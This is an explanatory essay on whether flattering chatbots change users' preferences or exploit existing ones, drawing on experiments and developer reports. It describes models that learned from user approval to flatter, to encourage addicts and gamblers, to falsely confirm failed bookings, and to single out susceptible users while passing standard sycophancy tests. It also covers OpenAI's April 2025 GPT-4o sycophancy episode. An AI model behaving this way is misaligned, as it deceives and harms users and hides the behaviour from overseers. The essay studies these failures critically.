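# Do flattering chatbots change what users want, or exploit what they already wanted?

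## What it means to change a preference or to exploit one

In research on chatbots, sycophancy, or flattery, means affirming a user's views, actions or self-image whether or not the facts warrant it. Companies train chatbots partly on approval from users or paid raters, and because people often approve of flattery, this training can make chatbots flatter users. It is disputed whether flattery changes the preferences of users who enjoy it or only gives them something they already wanted.

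Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and tells a chatbot he wants to cut her off. The chatbot praises his resolve, and he gives the reply a thumbs up. Two months later he consults it every day and prefers it to his friends.

That record fits two readings. The first is that his preferences stayed the same. He has always liked hearing that he is in the right, and he turned to the chatbot because his friends sometimes argued with him and it didn't. The second is that he began with an ordinary tolerance for argument and fondness for his friends, and two months of easy agreement reduced both. Both readings can be true. An old craving for vindication may explain the thumbs up, while the daily use that followed may have changed whom he wants to talk to.

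The man is invented, but conversations like his are common. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 from separate users, and selected those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Myra Cheng of Stanford began studying the subject after learning that undergraduates were asking chatbots to draft their breakup texts. Her team tested 11 models and found that they endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*.

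### Preference, belief, mood and habit

The entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone favours one thing over another. It treats a preference as a state of mind and a choice as an action. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. The comparative definition suits the man better because his case depends on how he ranks things, and it draws attention to both of the things being compared. If his friends took his sister's side and stopped ringing, he may have turned to the chatbot without valuing friendship any less.

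A belief is about what is true, while a preference is about what someone would rather have. Many preferences rest on beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and she may well drop the preference if she drops the belief. Similarly, a chatbot might convince the man that his sister has lied to him for years. He would then want to be rid of her, though what he wants from a sister would not have changed. Some economists have held that nearly all apparent changes of preference are of this kind.

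*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks, and anger after a quarrel plausibly does something similar. If the man wants his sister gone at eleven at night but not at breakfast, his mood has passed and his preferences have not changed much. The boundary between moods and preferences is partly a convention, and philosophers sometimes count such states as preferences too. But the answer to a question about two months of use depends on whether he still wants her gone once the anger has passed.

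Habit is a tendency to repeat an act without weighing it. The man may open the chatbot before bed because he opened it yesterday. Franklin and colleagues include habits among preferences, but the distinction matters in this case. A man who was acting from habit alone might well pick a friend over the chatbot if both were in front of him and equally easy to reach. Habits can still become preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly where the original preference was weak or uncertain.

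One person's preferences can also conflict. Kanwal and Tran sort them into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. The man may want relief tonight and also want his sister to still be in his life in ten years. A reply that gives him relief but damages that relationship still satisfies a real preference. He may even disapprove of the want it satisfies, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke.

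### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices. If someone takes X when Y was also on offer, the observer concludes that they like X at least as well as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not accept so strict a definition.

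Researchers have used recommender systems to model how software might change what people want. A recommender system is software that selects items, such as videos, songs or posts, from a large stock and shows them to a user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a loop in which the system shows a list, the user picks something from it, and the history of lists and picks determines the next list. Nobody observes the user's preferences directly, so anyone who wants to know them must infer them from the picks. Recommender systems run largely on these inferred preferences, which are called revealed preferences. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry now relies less on users' own ratings because they predict behaviour less well. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system built to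 maximise engagement over the long run has an incentive to move its users towards the easier ones.

What people say they want from chatbots seems to differ from what they approve of in use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) start from an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. They then randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. One version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement. On a separate test of truthfulness, in which a simulated user kept pushing back, it scored 81.9%, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Participants nonetheless rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. This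 doesn't show that any individual said one thing and wanted another, because the survey respondents were different people and each participant used only one version, so nobody chose between them.

The man's thumbs up is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A choice reveals a preference only when there is an alternative, and he saw only one reply. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) classes training on human feedback as learning from stated preferences, which seems right for a button that means "I liked this". A team at Meta, by contrast, treats a heart emoji as an implicit signal of satisfaction. Either way, the user is judging one reply at one moment, and may later change their mind. In an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, reported in The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, users whose decision-making the chatbot had undermined gave those conversations positive ratings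 at first.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot infer both an agent's preferences and how rational it is from its behaviour without making normative assumptions. A thumbs up for a flattering answer could come from a clear-headed user who values praise or from one who values candour but had a weak moment.

### Exploitation and shaping

Exploitation means gaining a user's approval by using a desire or weakness they already had, without changing it. Shaping means changing what a user wants, or how much they want it, from what it would otherwise have been. Either can happen without anyone intending it.

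The second definition depends on the word "otherwise." After a bitter family quarrel, a man might drift away from his friends even without a chatbot, so comparing his preferences in March and May can credit the chatbot with changes that would have happened anyway. The right comparison is with the same man living through the same two months without the chatbot. The part of the change that the system caused is the "induced preference shift" in the title of Carroll and colleagues' paper. Researchers have to estimate this shift because they can't observe both versions of those two months.

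Shaping someone's preferences isn't always bad; a good teacher shapes what pupils enjoy reading. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) distinguishes self-development, which people undertake themselves and generally welcome, from manipulation, in which an outside party deliberately changes their preferences without permission. By that definition, a person can be manipulated even if they know exactly how it works. Exploitation can harm someone without changing their preferences at all, for example by ending a man's relationship with his sister.

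### Three things the man might want

The record does not distinguish between wanting flattery itself, wanting to be rid of his sister, and wanting to confide in a chatbot rather than a person. Each of these preferences involves a separate comparison, and the evidence that people hold it differs.

It is unclear whether people want flattery as such. In the experiment of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) seems to show the opposite. In that experiment, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But the two experiments made different comparisons. The first added flattery to an ordinary chatbot, and ordinary chatbots already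 agree with users a good deal (Naveed and Fain's unmodified model sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test). The second compared a sycophantic chatbot with chatbots that flattered less. Naveed and Fain found both patterns in one study, with a penalty for the accurate version and no detectable gain from extra sycophancy. My best guess is that people mind contradiction more than they enjoy extra praise, which could explain all these results, but none of the experiments tested that directly.

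When explaining their choice, people who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Live Science reports that participants in Cheng's experiments judged flattering and non-flattering chatbots to be objective at the same rate. So the man may want an impartial judge to side with him, and think the chatbot is one. He may not want anything he would recognise as flattery.

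The break with his sister happens outside the conversation. His thumbs up would look the same whether he had wanted the break for years and came looking for permission, or said it in anger and came to mean it because the chatbot took him at his word.

His choice of confidant is about who listens, regardless of the topic or the verdict. Suppose that by May his taste for praise is as strong as it was in March. His anger has cooled and he is speaking to his sister again. But he now finds his friends tiring, and takes his troubles to the chatbot even when his friends are free. The chatbot has then exploited his taste for praise and changed whom he wants to confide in, but it has not lastingly changed the relationship he wants with his sister.

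A sceptic could reply that even the last of these is an old taste in new circumstances, because he always ranked listeners by how readily they agreed and has now found a more agreeable one. The objection is fair, and anyone claiming that the chatbot shaped his preferences has to rule it out. One test is whether he would be just as satisfied with a friend who agreed as readily and was available at any hour. If he would, the old taste explains the whole record. If he would still want the chatbot, the taste for agreement isn't the full explanation, and we would need to know whether whatever else draws him to it was already there in March.

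### How approval enters training

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines, the developer then has the model write several responses to a prompt, scores them, and updates the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

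In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approval comes from paid raters who follow written guidelines. They often compare two responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and then scores new responses in their place.

Meta has also trained its chatbot on the reactions of ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people can attach to the chatbot's replies, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. The team assembled a million replies, selected so that 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, given the conversation before it. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest combined score. That score gave weights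 of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, each judged by a separate reward model, and weighted hearts at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In live tests, the version with the lower weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the other raised it by 28%.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already liked the chatbot's manner when they arrived would produce this correlation without any change in what they wanted.

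In this scheme, the reward depends on a single reply, not on what the man will want two months later. Training pools the reactions of very many people, so the reply he liked reflected what earlier users and raters had rewarded, and his own thumbs up can only affect later versions. A chatbot trained this way can still treat people differently, because it can learn to tell from the conversation which users respond well to flattery.

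## What training on user approval teaches a chatbot to do

Researchers can test whether a chatbot would learn to single out susceptible users, meaning those who approve of replies that harm or mislead them. To avoid exposing real people to the result, they have one model play the chatbot and another play the users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) reports an experiment of this kind and calls susceptible users "gameable". Carroll and Dragan worked on both this paper and the 2022 paper about recommender systems.

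### How the experiment worked

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 conversation openings, each with an invented person and a problem. Llama replied as the chatbot, and a second model, usually another copy of Llama, played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the simulated user was to give each one. For example, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 gave a score of 7.2.

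The team ranked each batch of conversations by score, treated the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model on the two groups using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. This suits real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because a user normally sees only one reply. The team ran the updated model on a new batch and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising. No opening appeared twice in a run, so memorising good replies would not have helped.

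Nobody instructed the model to flatter or deceive. Its replies varied at random, as they always do, and the ratings determined which variations survived.

### What the model learned in each setting

In the therapy-talk setting, a user describes a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft and wants support for giving in to it, which the trained model provided. In one transcript, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets, and the model praises the plan as clever.

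The political setting was similar, with users asking questions that revealed their politics. The model already leaned towards their side before training, and after training it agreed with the most extreme users.

In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight, a hotel room or a table, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users gave low ratings to replies that mentioned errors. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to ask for more details as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

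In the fourth setting, action advice, undecided users ask whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and the simulated users then took the risky step far more often.

Before training, the model behaved well apart from some lapses in action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The team found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, though they had tuned the training less carefully for these and expected the results to understate the effect. These are all weak models by current standards, so the results mainly show that the pattern isn't peculiar to one model.

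### Why approval can reward a bad reply

Williams and colleagues give four reasons why real users' feedback might reward harmful behaviour. People like validation and replies that support their biases. They rate a reply straight away, though its harms may take months to appear. They often can't see what the chatbot did, or don't know enough to judge it. Finally, some users may reward bad replies on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small volume of malicious feedback was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

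Only the first of these reasons involves a taste for flattery. In the booking setting, users approve of a false confirmation because they don't know it's false, and even a traveller who dislikes flattery and just wants a ticket would give it a thumbs up. So a chatbot that gains unearned approval may not have exploited a weakness for praise or changed what anyone wants.

### Finding two users in a hundred

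Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to gamble, so the team divided the therapy users into susceptible users and others. Notes shown to the chatbot described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. In the simulated ratings, susceptible users rewarded encouragement and the others rewarded advice against gambling.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. In two transcripts from a model trained with 10% susceptible users, a restaurant owner sends the same message. He has been off methamphetamine for three days and is afraid of losing his livelihood because he can barely stay awake. The model urges him to take a small dose when the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggests exercise or meditation when they describe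 him as willing to examine the effect of his addiction on his family.

An invented example shows why training on user approval leads a chatbot to encourage only susceptible users. Suppose 98 of every 100 users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the two susceptible users do the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone honest advice averages 7.88, one that encourages everyone averages 2.12, and one that encourages only the two susceptible users averages 8. Targeting gets the highest score, but a developer watching the average might not notice a gain of 0.12 over honesty.

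The model can learn to identify susceptible users from a cue unrelated to susceptibility. In one variation, the only difference it could see between the groups was their favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. It learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another variation, all the conversations opened identically, and the model had to tell users apart by what they wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Both variations used an even mix of the two groups, so they don't show how well the model would identify a small minority from such limited evidence.

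*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team's summary for the forum LessWrong, suggested that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris, and it may likewise need only enough examples of susceptible users to recognise a pattern. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so one in ten thousand of them would be 50,000 people.

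A model trained on paid raters' approval is less able to target individuals. It usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. When users rate the replies they receive, their messages contain clues about them that the model can use.

Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. The team ran a test of toxic language and standard tests of sycophancy, such as whether a model changes a correct quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Training often made little difference to the scores, even when every simulated user had been susceptible, and it made no difference when 2% had been. The test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

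The team also had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user, although in a few examples it explicitly mentioned exploiting the user's weaknesses. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model produces its answers, and the prompt pushed the model hard to explain its motives. But exploitation as defined earlier doesn't require intent, so the result doesn't depend on what the model was "trying" to do.

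As remedies, the team tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another model to screen out harmful conversations before training. Both helped in some settings and failed in others, and after screening, the chatbot sometimes steered users more subtly instead of lying outright.

### What it shows about preferences

The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a chatbot to exploit desires. It can't show that a chatbot changes them, and would miss even a powerful effect of flattery on real people's preferences, because a prompt fixes in advance how the simulated users give feedback. In the overspending conversations, for example, the prompt states that a susceptible user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and this remains true whatever the chatbot replies. The therapy conversations consist of a single exchange, and no user returns later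 wanting more encouragement.

Earlier work distinguished between AI systems that exploit a flaw in how their reward is calculated and those that alter the calculation itself, which is called tampering. When the reward comes from a person, altering the calculation could mean changing what that person values. Williams and colleagues called what they had found "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" better suited deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in preferences or values. They conceded that their results could be described mathematically as either gaming or tampering.

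When giving action advice, the chatbot comes closer to shaping what users want than it does in therapy talk. In therapy talk, it goes along with a strong desire the user already has. Users seeking action advice are unsure what to do, and what the chatbot leaves out affects their decision. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. The simulation is written so that users who go ahead have a good experience, which may make them more generous in their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot can therefore gain approval by getting users to go ahead.

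Suppose the man with the sister had been undecided, and the chatbot had talked about the peace and quiet he would gain but left out the family weddings he would miss. If he then broke with her, the chatbot might have changed what he wanted, or only misled him about what he would lose. Telling him about the weddings would help to show which had happened, because he would probably reconsider if he had acted on bad information. The simulation doesn't include this step. It records that the user acted and how the user felt, and both could happen without any change in what the user wanted.

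The team also tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two exchanges. They thought this was because their training method was weak, and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. These attempts did not show whether rewarding later approval would give a chatbot an incentive to change its users.

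The other main limit is that no real users took part. The authors admit that some of the set-up is artificial, including a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out pleasantly. They argue that only a small minority of real users need to behave like the simulated ones for their argument to hold. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. That makes the general mechanism more credible, but misleading an evaluator about a fact is very different from encouraging an addict. A better test would be whether real users reward replies that harm them.

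### Do real users reward harmful replies?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the study that The Decoder reported, examined conversations with Claude for signs that they could lead users to false beliefs, value judgements not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort the user's view of reality, occurred fewer than once in a thousand conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.

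The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Where the transcript suggested that harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, often with signs of regret, but still above average if they had adopted a false belief. People can't mark a chatbot down for a mistake they haven't noticed, which fits the point about ignorance better than the point about flattery.

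This is fairly good evidence that real users give the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated, but weaker evidence of what users prefer. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Ratings that favour harmful replies also don't automatically make a chatbot give more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out the risky behaviour and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest made risky replies neither much more nor much less common. So a typical reward model may not make a chatbot more likely to give these replies, but it may not make them less likely either if a developer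 adds another signal that favours them.

### What happened when developers used real approval

Meta's training on hearts comes closest to a live version of the 2024 experiment. Han and colleagues assigned users at random to versions of the chatbot, so the training caused the extra hearts. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery seems most likely to matter. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the version that gave hearts less weight and by 16% in the version that gave them more. The model that predicted hearts distinguished poorly between true and false replies, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals.

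The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained hardest on hearts, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Presumably few people wanted that. The chatbot had learned when people give hearts, so some of the increase in approval may have had little to do with satisfying users, let alone changing what they want.

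Training a chatbot harder for predicted approval can also backfire. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot built on Meta's Llama and trained to be engaging. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But in a live test, the number of users hardly changed, and they used the chatbot 2.9% less. Its replies also contained more emoji. The developers concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

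The two projects show that training on user approval, or on predictions of it, changes a chatbot that real people use, and that some of what the chatbot learns is an unintended result of the training signal. Neither project measured whether users' tastes changed, and neither reported looking for harm aimed at a small group of susceptible users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too flattering came about five months after Williams and colleagues published their results. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. If the man had told it that he wanted to cut off his sister, it might well have encouraged him.

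By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the chatbot's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including changes to the chatbot's memory and the use of fresher data, and that each had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

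This does not prove that thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI did not report the obvious test of training the same update without that data. It also had some evidence that memory could make sycophancy worse in certain cases. Still, the 2024 experiment gave outside observers reason to expect trouble from adding this signal, and OpenAI, which had all the data, partly blamed the signal.

The warning signs before release also resembled those in the experiment. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of its pre-release checks measured sycophancy specifically. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and released the model. It later said this was the wrong decision.

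In contrast to the experiment, OpenAI described a general change in the model's manner and did not suggest that it was limited to susceptible users. The breadth of the change probably helped the company catch it within days. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, the testers might not have noticed.

The episode was too short to reveal much about preferences. The full release lasted about three days, and OpenAI published no measurements of what people wanted before and after. But in its first account, the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Users who enjoy flattery at first may lose their taste for it with use, or they may like it as much as ever but discover that the advice that comes with it is poor. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future, which would help in either case,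 unless users are satisfied later because they have learned to want less.

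## The view that flattery serves desires people already had

The simplest explanation for why users reward flattery is that they liked affirmation long before they tried a chatbot. On this view, flattering chatbots make affirmation, which used to be scarce, easy to get without changing what users want. The Next Web's *Narcissism, Machiavellianism, and the people who lean hardest on AI* argues that chatbots mostly don't give people new problems but "feed the ones we already have".

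This view can explain heavy use, which might otherwise seem the best evidence that chatbots change what users want. Friends lose patience with hearing about the same quarrel, which limits how much reassurance people can get from them. Chatbots have no such limit, so the man who fell out with his sister may use one every day because he can now get as much reassurance as he already wanted.

Anyone who holds this view needs evidence that the desire existed before the chatbots and has not changed since. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

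### The desire for affirmation

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites research on two relevant tendencies, and this research predates today's chatbots. One tendency, which Peter Wason studied in 1960, is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of what one already believes. The other is that people sometimes believe good news more readily than bad. A chatbot that tells the man his sister was in the wrong appeals to both.

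People can also mistake agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

If flattering chatbots serve a desire people already had, the people who most want admiration should use them most. Kağan Kırcaburun of Düzce University tested something close to this in a survey of 677 adults, described by The Next Web. Of the four personality traits he examined, narcissism, which includes a desire for admiration, was the most consistent predictor of compulsive chatbot use that interferes with daily life. But he measured personality and chatbot use at the same time, so the survey can't show that the narcissism came first. Few participants had a serious problem with chatbot use.

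A fixed appetite should also have a limit, as hunger does, which could explain why participants in the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* didn't want extra flattery. The paper suggests that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. It also reports that the chatbot's advice moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved other participants. That is some evidence against the idea that regular use makes people more susceptible to flattery. But the result is about decisions, not tastes, and people choose how often to use AI, so the frequent users may have been different to begin with.

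### What people choose at first contact

The most direct evidence is the experiment in which 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. It was the last of five studies that Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The participants, all U.S. adults, described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it for three turns with each chatbot, in random order. The chatbots were labeled only as Models A, B and C, so participants weren't told which style each one used.

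If people had chosen at random, only about 33% would have picked the sycophantic chatbot. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference. Three turns gave the chatbot little time to change what anyone wanted. Cheng et al. (2026) also found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were more eager to keep using it.

The design also reduces a problem in Naveed and Fain's experiment, where participants rated the accurate chatbot lower but may have been reacting to its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three chatbots the same instructions about tone and conversational style, so they were meant to differ only in how they treated the user's views. They also had a second model remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which probably made it less warm than an ordinary chatbot. Even so, 45.4% of participants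 preferred one of the two alternatives to the flattering chatbot.

Larger collections of ratings suggest a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had compared replies from language models. The team used a model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user. They then took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the percentage in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

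The difference was 10.6 percentage points in ratings Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares different models' replies and votes for the better one, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to study diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had the facts right.

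The man may be wrong about his sister, so the figures for mistaken claims about morality or relationships are more relevant. For those claims, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was only 3.4 points among the crowdworkers, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the setting may explain some of this. Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the reply they like, while the Community Alignment task may have encouraged people to think about values. If so, people may enjoy undeserved validation but reward it only in some settings.

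### How new the participants were to chatbots

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026, when most participants in online studies had probably used chatbots already. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) questioned 530 people originally recruited through the same platform, Prolific, and found that only 2.1% had never used a language model by September 2025. The chatbots that people had used before the experiment were probably fairly agreeable, and may have strengthened their taste for agreement before they first talked to the study's chatbot.

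Two pieces of evidence make it less likely that chatbot use created the preference for flattery. Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues compared how people rated the support they got from a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and found no detectable difference in the results based on how often participants used AI. Anthropic also released its crowdworkers' ratings in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so everyday use of ChatGPT can't explain why those raters preferred agreement. However, they only slightly preferred agreement with mistaken claims about morality or relationships.

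People who have never used a chatbot would provide cleaner evidence. When Kirk and colleagues' participants first rated chatbot replies in 2023, 19.4% of them had never used a language model. Comparing these newcomers' ratings with those of experienced users could show whether the two groups rewarded flattery equally. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the newcomers may have had different tastes from early users before they ever tried a chatbot.

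### Whose affirmation people want

People may already want affirmation without wanting it from a chatbot. In their first study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation about it. They randomly assigned participants to imagine talking either to someone close to them or to a chatbot.

Participants valued emotional support (understanding and care) much more from a person than from a chatbot, by 0.77 standard deviations. The gap was 0.64 for esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths). There was no detectable gap for practical advice and new perspectives.

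In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one reported no more practical help, but they did report more emotional and esteem support, which people in the first study had mainly wanted from those close to them.

A defender of the view can reply that participants in the first study rated an imaginary conversation, and people can underestimate a source of comfort until they try it. Someone who finds a chatbot comforting has learned something about chatbots, but their desire for comfort may not have changed. Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophantic AI provides "what people have always sought from close others", although they conclude from a three-week study that it can also change how people approach those relationships.

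This reply works well for the man's desire for comfort, but less well for his choice of confidant. If he came to prefer the chatbot to his friends, the defender would have to show that what he learned about chatbots explains the whole reversal.

People surely wanted to talk without worrying about the impression they make before chatbots existed, and that desire could also explain part of it. The 2025 review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which undergraduates talked to a person face to face, to a person online or to the companion chatbot Replika. Those who talked to Replika worried less about how they came across. This desire could draw the man away from his friends even if the chatbot never flattered him. It explains less well why most people in Ibrahim's final study chose the sycophantic chatbot, because the other two options were also chatbots.

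Some people say they don't want constant affirmation. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a 2026 study of YouTube comments about AI companions, found that commenters with different attitudes to companions shared a concern that the chatbots agree too readily and never challenge the user. One valued her husband's disagreement and wrote, "I would not want a relationship that validated everything for me 24/7". These remarks are weak evidence of what the commenters would choose if they tried several chatbots, since someone who wants their spouse to argue with them may well still enjoy a chatbot that doesn't.

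### Whether the desire has stayed the same

In late 2023, the original PRISM project asked 1,500 people to write two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave, and had them rate replies from 21 models. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them for *PRISM-X*. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 76% were using them more often. When shown their old statements, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. If greater use had transformed what people wanted from AI, more of them might have disagreed.

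However, showing people their own words encourages them to agree, because finding fault with an old statement takes effort and rejecting it can feel inconsistent. When participants could edit their statements, 46.8% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, with an average of 121 characters added, removed or replaced, but that is about the length of a sentence, which is enough to add a new wish.

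The team also grouped the wishes in the statements by theme. Only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. The increase could reflect a new desire or an old one that people had only recently discovered a chatbot could satisfy. Asking participants to write a new statement before they saw the old one would have been a better test of stability.

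The statements may also reveal little about flattery. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people in the 2023 PRISM data. Before rating any replies, participants had scored the importance of seven qualities, which included factuality, safety and helpfulness but not validation. The researchers matched each quality with a measurable feature of the text, such as safety with the number of cautionary phrases.

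People who cared more about a quality gave almost no extra weight to the matching feature. The average difference was 0.09 rating points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100.

Stated preferences still partly matched people's choices. People who cared about a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, and those whose written feedback asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. People seem to describe the impression they want a reply to make, which may tell us little about the features that create it. For example, longer replies struck participants as more factual.

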